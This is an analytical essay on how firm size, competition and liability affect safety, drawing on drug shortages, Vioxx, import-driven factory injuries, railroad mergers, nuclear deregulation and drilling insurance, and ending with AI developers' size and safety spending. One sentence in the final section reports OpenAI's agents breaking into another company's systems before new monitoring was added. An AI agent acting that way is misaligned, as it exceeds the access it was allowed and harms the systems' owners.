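In 2011, 251 drugs went into shortage in the United States, and 73% of them were sterile injectables, which include many cancer drugs and anaesthetics. Woodcock and Wosinska, who worked at the FDA, explained why in a 2013 paper, *Economic and technological drivers of generic sterile injectable drug shortages*. Hospitals can't see how well a company makes a generic drug, and they assume that all approved versions are equally good, so they buy the cheapest. A manufacturer that spends more on quality can't charge more, and its competitors undercut it. Manufacturers therefore put off maintenance and upgrades until something goes wrong and they have to stop production.

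Suppose an upgrade would cost a manufacturer $1 million a year and cut the annual chance of a shutdown from 10% to 2%. If a shutdown costs the manufacturer $5 million, the upgrade saves it only $400,000 a year, so it doesn't upgrade. If a shutdown also does $50 million of harm to patients and hospitals, the upgrade is worth $4.4 million a year to society. A manufacturer that sells 5 million vials a year would upgrade if buyers paid just over 12 cents more per vial for a reliable supply.

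If the upgrade is a fixed cost, a plant four times as large would make it without being paid extra. But a plant with four times as many production lines may need four times as much new equipment.

The FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019) supports much of Woodcock and Wosinska's argument. FDA economists examined 163 drugs that went into shortage from 2013 to 2017. Manufacturing or quality problems preceded 62% of the shortages, while rising demand accounted for 12% and natural disasters for 5%. The drugs were mostly old and cheap, as the argument predicts. Their median time on the market was almost 35 years, and their median price was $8.73 per injection or pill. But 63% were injectables, which are harder to make than pills because they have to be sterile, so technical difficulty could also explain some of the pattern.

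*Resilience of Global Supply Chains and Generic Drug Shortages* (Galdin, 2024) tested more directly whether buyers reward reliability. It linked injectable drugs sold in the United States to the plants that made them and estimated how buyers chose between suppliers. Price strongly affected their choices, but a supplier's history of shortages had only a small, statistically insignificant effect.

Buyers may not care about reliability, or they may be unable to judge it because companies treat their plant locations as trade secrets. Galdin thinks the second explanation is more likely. In 2021 Vizient, a large purchasing group for hospitals, arranged to get information from the University of Utah on past shortages, which suggests that at least some buyers care about reliability.

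Better information might change what people buy. Ball and colleagues showed thousands of consumers and pharmacists drug labels with invented quality ratings. People preferred a five-star drug from India or China to a three-star one from the United States or Canada. According to GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs*, Woodcock and Wosinska had proposed something similar for hospitals, comparing it to restaurant hygiene grades. But choosing a label in an experiment is easier than paying more for a drug. In a proposal for Brookings (2023), Wosinska and Richard Frank argue that hospitals don't bear the full cost of shortages. If so, hospitals would pay too little for quality even if they could see it.

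Manufacturers can also save money by moving production to countries where FDA's oversight is weaker. Galdin found that drugs were 54% more likely to run short after their production moved entirely to Asia, and that the shortages lasted 130 days longer on average. Galdin also compared drugs whose production moved abroad with similar drugs still made in the United States and estimated an increase of only 13%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

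Some evidence suggests that patients are harmed too. Ball's testimony describes a study that matched generics made in India with American-made versions with the same active ingredient, form and method of use. The Indian versions had over 50% more reports of serious harm, and the gap was larger for older drugs, which have the lowest margins. These reports don't prove that a drug caused the harm, and their number also depends on how many people take each version.

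### Few sellers but low margins

Many generic drug markets are already very concentrated, which complicates any inference from Woodcock and Wosinska's argument that having fewer manufacturers would improve drug quality. FDA cites research showing that 40% of generic markets had only one manufacturer and that the median number was two. Even if two manufacturers split a market evenly, its Herfindahl index is 5,000, far above the level that American competition agencies consider highly concentrated.

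Prices in these markets are not necessarily high when there are few sellers. In June 2019, companies were not using 61% of their approvals to sell generic drugs, so a sole supplier that raised its price might soon have competitors. Hospitals also buy through large purchasing groups, and some contracts let a group leave if another manufacturer offers a lower price. OHE, a British health economics research organisation, reviewed the evidence and concluded that competition between manufacturers does not seem to be what lowers generic prices. It pointed to other causes, such as how buyers run tenders.

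Ball and colleagues' finding about recalls may still be right, because the number of approved versions of a drug could be a better measure of competitive pressure than the number of companies currently selling it. But the theory that market concentration funds safety depends on high profit margins, and a generic drug can have only one seller and still earn low margins.

Galdin's simulations suggest that rewarding quality could make markets more concentrated. Contracts that penalized manufacturers for failing to deliver would reduce shortages and leave patients better off, but would also raise prices and concentration. Researchers might then find that concentrated markets were more reliable, even though the penalties had caused both the concentration and the reliability.

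### How one plant can cause a national shortage

In November 2022, FDA inspectors found bags of shredded and torn quality records at a plant in India owned by Intas, one of the country's largest drug companies. The plant made about half of the cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, used in the United States. Intas stopped production, and by February 2023 the United States had a shortage. That spring, 70% of the large cancer centres that answered a National Comprehensive Cancer Network survey said they were short of cisplatin, and 93% said they were short of carboplatin, a related drug.

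A failure causes a shortage when other sources can't replace the lost supply. Brookings' *Drug shortages* lists second suppliers, spare capacity and stockpiles as the main protections. FDA reports that drug plants typically run at more than 80% of capacity, so they can increase output by at most about 25%. If a plant with half the market closes and the others increase output by 25%, supply falls to 62.5% of normal. Expanding a plant can take a year or more and cost over $100 million.

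Suppose each plant has a 5% chance a year of closing because of a quality problem. If one plant makes the country's entire supply of a drug, the supply has a 5% chance a year of stopping completely. If ten equal plants share the market and each can increase output by 25%, the country runs short only if at least three close at once. If closures are independent, the chance of that is about 1.2% a year. The single plant would have to be more than four times as safe as each of the ten to cause fewer shortages, and even then its shortages would be far worse.

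Relying on one plant to make a drug is dangerous in a similar way to storing all of a hazardous chemical at one site, except that the harm comes from losing the plant's output. The number of plants matters more than the number of companies. One company with five separate plants could provide a safer supply than three companies that all buy their active ingredient from the same factory.

Shortages have also become harder to end. US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, found in its latest annual report that 64% of products in shortage had been short for more than three years, and 39% for more than five (Haigney, 2026). Manufacturers also stopped making many more products in 2025, which US Pharmacopeia attributes partly to generic prices too low to sustain production.

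*Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages* (Wang, Ball and colleagues, 2025) found that FDA's most severe inspection result reduced the risk of later shortages, presumably because it forced companies to fix their plants. The Government Accountability Office reported that plants tended to develop shortages soon after receiving this result, which raises the worry that strict inspectors cause shortages by closing plants. But such plants were probably in trouble already, and the 2025 study used a statistical method designed to separate the effect of the result from the condition of the plant.

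### Vioxx and the safety of the drug itself

Merck was one of the world's largest drug companies when it began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. In a Merck trial of about 8,000 patients published the next year, 0.4% of those taking Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected patients' hearts. In 2002 FDA had the results added to the label, but Merck went on selling the drug. In September 2004 another Merck trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking a placebo, and Merck withdrew it. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at FDA, and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

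Merck's size helped to reveal the danger. A small company might have been able to afford a trial with only 500 patients in each group. At the same rates, that trial would have recorded, on average, about two heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx and fewer than one in the other group, a difference nobody would have noticed.

Merck was a large company, but it did not act quickly on what it found. Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003, which gave Merck a strong reason to prefer the innocent explanation. It also had a lot to lose. Its share price fell by about 27% on the day of the withdrawal, far more than airlines' share prices usually fall after a fatal crash, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits. Like BP before Texas City, Merck could afford to pay for the harm but did not prevent it.

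Small companies may have even more trouble giving up on a drug. In a 2004 working paper, Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein found that small companies with a single drug in development were more likely than large, established ones to move it from the first stage of human trials to the second, but had worse results in the second stage. A large company can drop one drug and work on another, while managers at a small one may lose their jobs if they drop its only drug. But the findings mainly concern whether drugs work, not whether they are safe, and most drugs at this stage never reach the market.

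Withdrawals are too rare to show whether large companies sell safer drugs. Zhang (2006) cites an FDA count of 14 prescription drugs withdrawn since 1996. If large and small companies had each sold half of all drugs, even a split of 11 withdrawals to 3 would have narrowly missed statistical significance. It is also often unclear which company a withdrawal should be attributed to. Small companies often sell or license promising drugs to large ones before approval, and mergers move drugs between companies afterwards.

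### What approval before sale does to differences between firms

Requiring approval before sale, as some people now propose for AI models, can stop a dangerous product whatever the size of the company selling it. In 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. While the company waited, doctors in other countries discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States.

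Approval also makes marketed drugs a poor guide to how careful companies would be without it. Suppose large and small companies each submit 100 drugs, and 10 of the large companies' drugs and 30 of the small companies' are dangerous. If reviewers approve every safe drug and reject 90% of the dangerous ones, 1.1% of the large companies' approved drugs and 4.1% of the small companies' are dangerous. Approval shrinks the gap from 20 percentage points to 3, but the small companies' approved drugs are still nearly four times as likely to be dangerous.

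Manufacturing rules work more like a minimum standard. FDA inspectors check whether a plant meets the rules, but not how far it exceeds them. Since buyers rarely pay for better quality, many companies have little reason to do more than the minimum. As with airlines, this should reduce the differences between large and small companies.

The rules can delay improvements. A company that sells a drug around the world may need permission from dozens of regulators to change its manufacturing process. The FDA cites an industry estimate that it would take about seven years to plan an upgrade to sterile production equipment and get every country's approval. Large companies can more easily afford to run the old and new equipment side by side while they wait.

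Approval also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep making a drug well. RAPS describes a study led by the economist Emily Cuddy that examined FDA inspections of foreign plants from 2012 to 2022. The longer a plant had gone without an inspection, the less likely it was to follow the rules.

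## Sudden changes in competition, mergers and liability

Ball and colleagues found more serious recalls among drugs with more competitors, but those drugs may also have come from older plants. Natural experiments reduce this problem because the firms did not choose the change that affected them. Researchers have used a surge of imports, the restructuring of regulated industries, and new rules about who pays for harm as natural experiments. These studies come closest to showing cause and effect, although few provide much evidence about firm size.

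### Chinese imports and factory injuries

*The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health* (McManus and Schaur, 2014) tests whether competition makes factories more dangerous. American imports from China grew very quickly from the mid-1990s, and much faster in some industries than in others. McManus and Schaur had injury records from 1996 to 2007 for 172,188 manufacturing plants, most with at least 40 workers. They compared the change in each plant's injury rate over periods of up to six years with the growth of Chinese imports in the plant's industry.

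Simply comparing import growth with accidents could mislead, because if Americans buy more furniture, imports rise, but American furniture factories also get busier and may have more accidents as a result. McManus and Schaur therefore used only the part of import growth that they could predict from China's exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture is selling better in all of these countries, the most likely reason is that China has become better at making it.

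Their equation lets the effect vary with plant size:

change in log injury rate = β₁ × import growth + β₂ × import growth × log(workers at the plant) + other factors

The study found that imports increased injury rates, but less at larger plants. Average import growth over five years (about 128%) added 13 percentage points to the growth of injury rates at the smallest tenth of plants and 10 points at the median plant. Injury rates were falling at the time, so a small plant's rate that would otherwise have fallen by 20% fell by about 7%. Plants with more than 250 workers showed no clear effect.

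McManus and Schaur estimate that imports caused an average of 0.51 extra injuries and illnesses a year per 100 workers, and 1.02 at the smallest plants. That amounts to 62,000 to 90,000 extra cases a year from 2001 to 2007, or about 7% of all cases in manufacturing.

They also used a change in trade policy. Until 2001, Congress voted every year on whether to keep tariffs on Chinese goods low. The United States then made the low rates permanent. The tariffs did not change, but Chinese companies no longer had to worry that they would rise. This mattered most in industries where the threatened increase was largest. Over the next five years, the change added about 6 percentage points to the growth of injury rates at the smallest tenth of plants. It had no clear effect at medium-sized or large plants.

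McManus and Schaur's explanation is that a firm pays for many of its injuries later, and only if it is still in business. Suppose an injury raises a firm's insurance premiums by $10,000 a year for five years. A firm that is sure to survive will pay $50,000. A firm with a 20% chance of closing each year can expect to pay only about $27,000, so it has less reason to slow production to prevent the injury. This explanation combines the judgment-proof problem with the argument that firms behave better when they expect future profits.

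However, McManus and Schaur did not observe which plants were close to closing. They assumed that small plants were in more danger of closing, because other research had found that imports mostly drive out the least productive firms. They also measured plant size rather than company size, and RAND's figures on factory deaths show that this difference can matter a lot.

### Evidence from companies facing more competition

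Two other studies also found that competition makes companies less safe. In *Import penetration and workplace safety*, Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023) used the same method of predicting Chinese imports from China's exports to other rich countries, with injury records from 2002 to 2011. They found that imports increased injury rates, and suggest this was because companies had less money to invest in safety and workers who feared for their jobs followed safety procedures less carefully. Heavy drinking also increased, especially among men, which could be a sign of stress about losing their jobs.

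Injuries rose less at companies in more concentrated markets, and at those with more distinctive products or stronger unions, according to a summary of the study, Temple University's *Import penetration and workplace safety*. The result for concentrated markets is some of the most direct evidence that concentration can protect safety, and it fits the theory that higher margins pay for safety. But it only covers how much injuries rose when imports arrived, so companies in concentrated markets could have had higher injury rates to begin with.

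Islam, Loriot and Rahman (2025), in *The impact of product market competition on workplace safety*, studied the effect of cuts in import tariffs instead. A tariff cut makes foreign goods cheaper, so companies in the affected industries suddenly face tougher competition. Violations of safety rules rose significantly after the cuts. Pressure from stock-market analysts made the increase larger, while unions made it smaller. The finding about analysts resembles Madsen's finding that airlines had the most accidents when they were close to their financial targets.

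Recorded violations also depend on how often inspectors visit, and inspectors may visit struggling companies more often, perhaps because worried workers complain more. The published summaries of these two studies give the direction of the effects but not their size, so McManus and Schaur provide the only good estimate of how much harm import competition does.

### Why another study found fewer injuries

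Lai, Lu and Ng (2022), in *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, found the opposite, with injury rates falling more in industries where imports grew more. They compared whole industries from 1992 to 2011, again using Chinese exports to the same eight countries to predict American imports.

Their main example compares an industry where Chinese imports have 0.3% of the market with one where the share is 7.1%. They calculate that the second would have about 0.9 fewer injuries and illnesses a year per 100 workers, or 12% of the average. But they use an approximation that works only for small changes. Applying their equation directly gives a fall of 3.3, or more than 40% of the average, which is hard to believe. For more serious injuries, the estimate was not statistically significant once they adjusted for unions and inspections.

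They also compared each industry's injury rate in 1991 with its rate in 2011. By this method, imports explain about 67% of the fall in injury rates. An earlier version of the paper, *Import Competition and Workplace Safety of the U.S. Manufacturing Sector* (Lai, Lu and Ng, 2019), put the share at around 12%.

Lai and colleagues think injury rates fell because imports eliminated dangerous jobs faster than safe ones. They divided occupations into five groups by how dangerous they were in 1992–93. Between 1992 and 2011, the share of manufacturing workers in the most dangerous group fell from 25% to 23%, while the share in the safest group rose from 14% to 18%. These shifts were larger in industries with more import competition.

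These shifts are too small to account for most of the improvement. If each of the five groups had kept its 1992 injury rate, the change in the mix of jobs would have reduced the overall rate by only about 9%. The overall rate fell by more than 60%, mainly because jobs in every group became safer. The change in mix therefore explains roughly a seventh of the fall, and imports caused only part of that change. Lai and colleagues looked for evidence that imports made individual jobs safer and found none. The figure of 12% is therefore much more plausible than 67%, although this calculation misses any shifts within the five groups.

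The mix of jobs inside each plant also can't explain why the studies disagree. If a plant closes its foundry and keeps its design office, its injury rate falls, and this drop would appear in McManus and Schaur's data too.

The years studied are unlikely to explain why the studies' results differ, because Lai and colleagues' data cover 1992 to 2011, which includes all the years in both McManus and Schaur's study and Deng and colleagues'. The length of time compared may matter more. Lai and colleagues' strongest results compare two dates 20 years apart, while McManus and Schaur looked at no more than six years. Competition could make plants more dangerous at first and have a different effect after the weakest ones have closed.

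The most likely explanation is the unit of analysis. McManus and Schaur could measure a change only at plants that were still open at the end of each period, while an industry's injury rate also changes when plants close. Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers at dangerous plants, with 10 injuries per 100 workers, and 1,000 at safer plants, with 4 per 100. The industry's rate is 7.0. Imports then force half of the dangerous plants to close, and the injury rate rises by a tenth at every plant that stays open. The industry's rate still falls to 6.6, because a smaller share of its workers are now at dangerous plants.

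Lai and colleagues give the same kind of explanation and say that their results do not contradict McManus and Schaur's. One of their findings supports this explanation. Their equation implies that imports increased injuries in industries where fewer than about 47% of employees were production workers. These industries had fewer dangerous jobs to lose, so the effect of pressure on the remaining workers would be easier to see. But production workers made up 72% of employees in the average industry, so this result depends on a few unusual industries. Nobody has shown that the plants that closed were the more dangerous ones.

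Lai and colleagues also tested the 2001 change in trade policy and found no effect on injuries. But they noticed that injury rates in more exposed industries were already moving differently from those in less exposed industries before 2001. This casts some doubt on McManus and Schaur's similar test, which allowed for steady differences in trend between industries but not for changing trends.

The three studies that follow plants and companies are better evidence on whether competition makes a particular firm less safe, and all three find that it does. An industry's average injury rate may still fall if its most dangerous work moves abroad. Some of that work continued in China, and American records do not include injuries there.

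Import competition brings new rivals and takes away sales at the same time, so many of the affected firms were shrinking. These studies therefore cannot show whether firms also become less safe when they gain rivals in a growing market.

### Railroad mergers

In 1980 the Staggers Rail Act gave American freight railroads more freedom to set prices and abandon unprofitable lines, and many of them later merged. The number of large railroads fell from 80 in 1976 to 8 in 2015, while annual accidents fell from 12,152 to 2,407. The drop in accidents could have had causes unrelated to the mergers, such as better track and equipment.

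In *Safety in Numbers?*, Shashoua, Sridhar and Mittal tried to separate the effects of mergers from those of these national changes. They calculated a Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, for railroads in each state and quarter from the mid-1970s to 2016 and compared it with the number of accidents. They used fixed effects to control for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected a whole region in the same year. States where concentration rose more than elsewhere in their region had fewer accidents.

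A 2,000-point rise in the index was associated with about one fewer accident per state per quarter, compared with an average of 18. Shashoua and colleagues also express this as a 0.4% fall in accidents for every 1% rise in concentration, but that figure applies to 2016, when accidents were less common. At the averages for the whole period, the same estimate implies a fall of about 0.14%.

The result seems to reverse among the large railroads alone, which had more accidents where the index was higher. But that analysis holds constant the number of large railroads in the state, which a merger would reduce. Each additional large railroad was associated with 6.8 more accidents a quarter, so a merger that removed one and added 2,000 points to the index would be associated with about 3.5 fewer accidents a quarter. The apparent reversal shows how much the result depends on which factors the analysis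 holds constant, not that mergers are dangerous.

A more serious problem is that Shashoua and colleagues did not know how many miles each railroad ran in each state, so they divided each railroad's national mileage equally among the states where it operated. If a railroad ran half its miles in Texas and the rest in nine other states, this method would assign Texas only a tenth of them. Both the index and the adjustment for traffic depend on these figures. A merger could therefore seem to have made a state safer when the state had only lost traffic. Dividing the mileage according to the size of each state's labour force gave a similar but less precise result.

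Shashoua and colleagues suggest that merged railroads are safer because they invest more, need fewer hours of work, and less often have to move freight cars from one company's trains to another's. The last reason is plausible because moving cars between trains is dangerous. But they attribute 67% of the effect to investment, 78% to working hours and 68% to moving fewer cars, which adds up to more than 200%, so the three must overlap. This part of the analysis also leaves out the adjustment for national trends, so the results may partly reflect concentration, investment and safety all increasing over the same decades.

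The study found no effect on fatal accidents, which were too rare to provide a good test. It also did not examine safety before and after any particular merger. Union Pacific took over Southern Pacific in 1996, and the next summer it had severe congestion and a series of fatal collisions. American regulators have since required large railroads to plan how they will keep operations safe during a merger. The first few years after a merger may be less safe than later years, as with fast-growing trucking companies.

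### Nuclear plants after deregulation

American nuclear plants provide a better comparison group. For decades, state regulators had set electricity prices to cover the costs of the utilities that owned the plants. From the late 1990s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Critics feared that the new owners would compromise safety to save money, as others had feared airlines would after deregulation 20 years earlier.

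Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the half that remained under price regulation, before and after the sales. This comparison removes the effects of national trends, such as better technology, and of lasting differences between plants. The reactors that changed hands had fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure among workers. Hausman describes the individual estimates as noisy because such events are rare, and mainly concludes that safety did not get worse.

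Even that is notable, because the plants were also running more, which left more time for something to go wrong. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mostly because shutdowns were shorter.

The evidence that safety improved is fragile. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The most cautious conclusion is that competition did not make the reactors noticeably less safe.

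This result and the studies of imports seem to conflict, but both fit the theory that a firm takes care when it has future profits to protect. A nuclear plant costs a lot to build and little to run. If a reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and earns $20 more for each one than it costs to produce, its owner loses $480,000 for every day the reactor is shut. A shutdown hurt a regulated utility less, because it could often recover its costs from customers anyway. Deregulation therefore gave owners more to lose from an accident, while imports gave manufacturers less.

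Hausman points out that this incentive works only if a regulator will shut unsafe plants. It may also fail at a plant that is about to close permanently, because its owner, like the owner of a failing factory, has no future profits to lose. An owner's losses would also be far smaller than the damage from a major nuclear accident. None of the events Hausman counted was a disaster, so the study can measure disaster risk only indirectly.

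Many of the reactors also ended up with the same few owners. Davis and Wolfram report that the three largest companies came to control a third of the country's nuclear capacity. Hausman's comparison does not separate the effect of belonging to a larger company from the effects of competitive prices and new management, so nuclear power provides no clear evidence about mergers.

### Employers with few rivals for workers

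A merger can also reduce the number of employers competing for workers. A miner who thinks a mine is unsafe can threaten to leave, but the threat means little if no other mine is nearby. *Does Employer Monopsony Power Increase Occupational Accidents?* tested this with non-union coal mines in Kentucky in the late 1970s. Accident rates were lower in areas where miners had many other employers within easy driving distance.

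This evidence compares different places rather than using a natural experiment, and an area with many mines may also have easier coal to dig or more experienced miners. The paper's mathematical model also gives a mixed result. Firms enter an area one after another, and each new firm except the second reduces the average accident rate, but different assumptions could give different results.

If the finding is right, a company with fewer competitors for customers could have more money for safety, but fewer competitors for workers would reduce the pressure to spend it. The mines where Kentucky coal miners could work all sold a similar product, so a merger between neighbouring mines would mainly have reduced the miners' choice of employer. Imports may have a similar effect on workers. When imports lead factories to close, the remaining workers have fewer other jobs to go to and may put up with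 more danger.

### Insurance for Texas oil drillers

The best test of the judgment-proof problem comes from oil and gas drilling. A driller can pollute groundwater, or go bankrupt and leave wells that somebody else has to seal. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring drillers to buy private insurance, usually a bond, to cover damage they couldn't pay for themselves. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared how small and large drillers responded. Large drillers could already pay for most of the harm they might cause, so the law should have had much less effect on them.

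Violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers after Texas passed the law in June 2001, while large drillers showed no meaningful change. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) adds that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the industry and others reduced their production. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records, and some expensive wells that may not have been worth drilling stopped producing.

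The law worked partly because insurers looked at each driller's finances and safety record when they set its premium. Suppose a driller with $50,000 in assets could cause $250,000 of damage, and the chance of this is 20% if it is careless and 2% if it is careful. Without insurance, being careful saves the driller an expected $9,000. If the driller has to insure the other $200,000 at a fair price, being careful also reduces its premium from $40,000 to $4,000. The total saving is then $45,000, which equals the full reduction in expected damage. If every driller paid the same premium, as airlines more or less did, being careful would still save the driller only $9,000.

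Boomhower's results are good evidence that small firms were less careful because they did not have to pay for all the harm they caused. A general improvement in technology would probably have reduced violations at large firms too. The results also show that a liability rule can change the structure of an industry. After 2001, larger companies produced more of Texas's oil and small drillers had fewer violations, both because of the insurance requirement. Someone who didn't know about the requirement might conclude that violations fell only because production shifted to larger companies.

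### Small firms and protected parent companies

Stricter liability without compulsory insurance can increase the number of small firms in an industry. Some diseases develop years after workers are exposed to dangerous substances. If a large company moves hazardous work to a small one, the small company may have little money left to pay claims by the time anyone falls ill. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied the period from 1967 to 1980, when American companies faced growing liability for such diseases. They compared the growth in the number of small firms in more and less hazardous industries, and estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20%.

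The estimate is based on counts of firms, not injuries, so it cannot show that the small firms were less careful. Other changes could also have encouraged small firms to enter hazardous industries. But if the estimate is even partly right, comparisons of accident rates by firm size make large companies look safer than they are, because some small firms do dangerous work that large companies deliberately passed to them.

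A large company can also protect itself from liability by putting hazardous work in a subsidiary. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company does not have to pay for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution just because it owns and controls the subsidiary. The ruling gave parent companies more new protection in parts of the country where courts had previously been more willing to make them pay.

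Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries' plants in areas where a legal change gave parent companies more protection from liability with plants in areas where the law had changed less. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parents gained protection. These plants invested less in equipment to reduce pollution, and they do not seem to have produced more.

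The ruling is an especially useful test because it changed who would pay for pollution without changing any company's size or adding competitors. The companies could still afford to control pollution, but they had less reason to. Emissions are mostly a routine part of production, so the result may not apply equally to explosions and other accidents. Still, it shows that a parent company's wealth encourages care only to the extent that victims or the government can make the parent pay.

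### Results on size, competition and who pays

| Study | What changed or differed | Result | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| McManus and Schaur | Chinese imports, 1996–2007 | Injury growth 13 points higher at the smallest plants; no clear effect above 250 workers | Competition, with different effects by plant size |
| Deng and colleagues | Chinese imports, 2002–2011 | More injuries, but a smaller increase in concentrated markets | Competition |
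| Islam and colleagues | Tariff cuts | More safety violations | Competition |
| Lai and colleagues | Chinese imports, 1992–2011 | Fewer injuries across whole industries | Competition, including closures and changes in jobs |
| Shashoua and colleagues | Railroad concentration by state | About one fewer accident a quarter per 2,000 points | Competition and size together |
| Hausman | Sale of reactors into competitive markets | No worse, possibly safer | Competition, ownership and size together |
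| *Does Employer Monopsony Power Increase Occupational Accidents?* | Number of nearby employers | Fewer accidents where miners had more choice | Competition for workers |
| Ringleb and Wiggins | Growing liability for slow-developing diseases | About 20% more small corporations | Who pays, and its effect on size |
| Boomhower | Compulsory insurance for drillers | Fewer violations at small firms; no clear change at large ones | Who pays, with different effects by firm size |
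| Akey and Appel | Less liability for parent companies | 5% to 9% more toxic emissions | Who pays |

None of these studies isolates the effect of a firm's size from the effects of its competition, ownership and liability. Size matters in the Texas study because small drillers had less to lose, and compulsory insurance reduced that difference without making them larger. In the studies of imports, small plants may have done worse because they were more likely to close. A large company that expected to close, or that could leave its victims unpaid, would have similar reasons to neglect safety.

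## What is known about AI developers' size, safety spending and incidents

No government keeps records on frontier AI developers like those Texas kept on oil drillers, which covered small and large firms in the same way and so let Boomhower compare them. There are only a handful of these developers, and public information about them comes mostly from their own announcements, press reports and a few outside tests.

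### Size by staff, sales, valuation and computing power

The most detailed figures are for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had 5,300 employees at the end of September and $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of the year. Alphabet, which owns Google, had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024 and $350 billion in revenue that year. Anthropic therefore has about 3% as many employees as Alphabet had then. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion, which is 19% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue.

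The choice of measure can also change which company is larger. Michigan Public (2026) reports valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, so it overtook OpenAI within a few months.

OpenAI probably still spends more than Anthropic on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a note by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026. Its spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. If that tripled in both 2025 and 2026, OpenAI would spend about $63 billion in 2026, compared with an annual rate of close to $40 billion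 at Anthropic.

Some developers are also small parts of much larger companies. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was valued at $1.77 trillion when it sold shares to the public in June 2026, but that figure includes its rocket and satellite businesses. The whole company is the right unit for judging who could pay for an accident, but the AI unit is better for counting the people who work on AI safety.

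These companies also change size faster than most of the firms in the industrial studies. Mowshowitz's figures imply that Anthropic's revenue was about three and a half times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as in the first. Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it currently earns. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, which is six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. A company with a very high valuation can therefore still run short of cash if its sales stop growing.

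### What developers disclose about safety spending

No frontier AI developer appears to publish an annual safety budget or an audited count of its safety staff. The closest figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things for developers to report, including how they divide their compute.

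This figure covers one week at one company, Anthropic, which itself decided what counted as safety work. It leaves out staff time and the compute that serves customers. Most safety spending at the Ontario employers went on people's time, so a measure that leaves out staff time could miss a lot. If half of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and development, 6% of that half would be about $300 million a quarter.

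OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's 6% is a share of all its research compute, so the two figures do not show which company spends more. OpenAI announced the monitoring in August 2026, a month after its agents had broken into another company's systems. Like Alcoa's spending after three fatal accidents, the extra spending may reflect greater danger as well as greater care.

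Anthropic's share-offering documents give more detail about who makes decisions than about what the company spends on safety. According to *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), a trust generally elects a majority of the board, and its members are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. But experts told Ortutay (*Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, 2026) that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society.

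Mowshowitz's list of ten main points from the filing does not include a safety budget. He thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. If he is right, companies may understate safety spending in documents for investors and overstate it in publicity.

Some safety costs, such as lost sales, would never appear in a budget. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage rules, or $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion of the first half's revenue. Enforcing the rules sooner would reduce sales. But Anthropic told investors that it could lose staff if they felt it was not living up to its safety values, which gives it a financial reason to be careful.

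### Outside ratings of safety practices

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies a D or lower. The grades did not rise with company size. Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba scored lower than Anthropic and OpenAI despite having far more employees.

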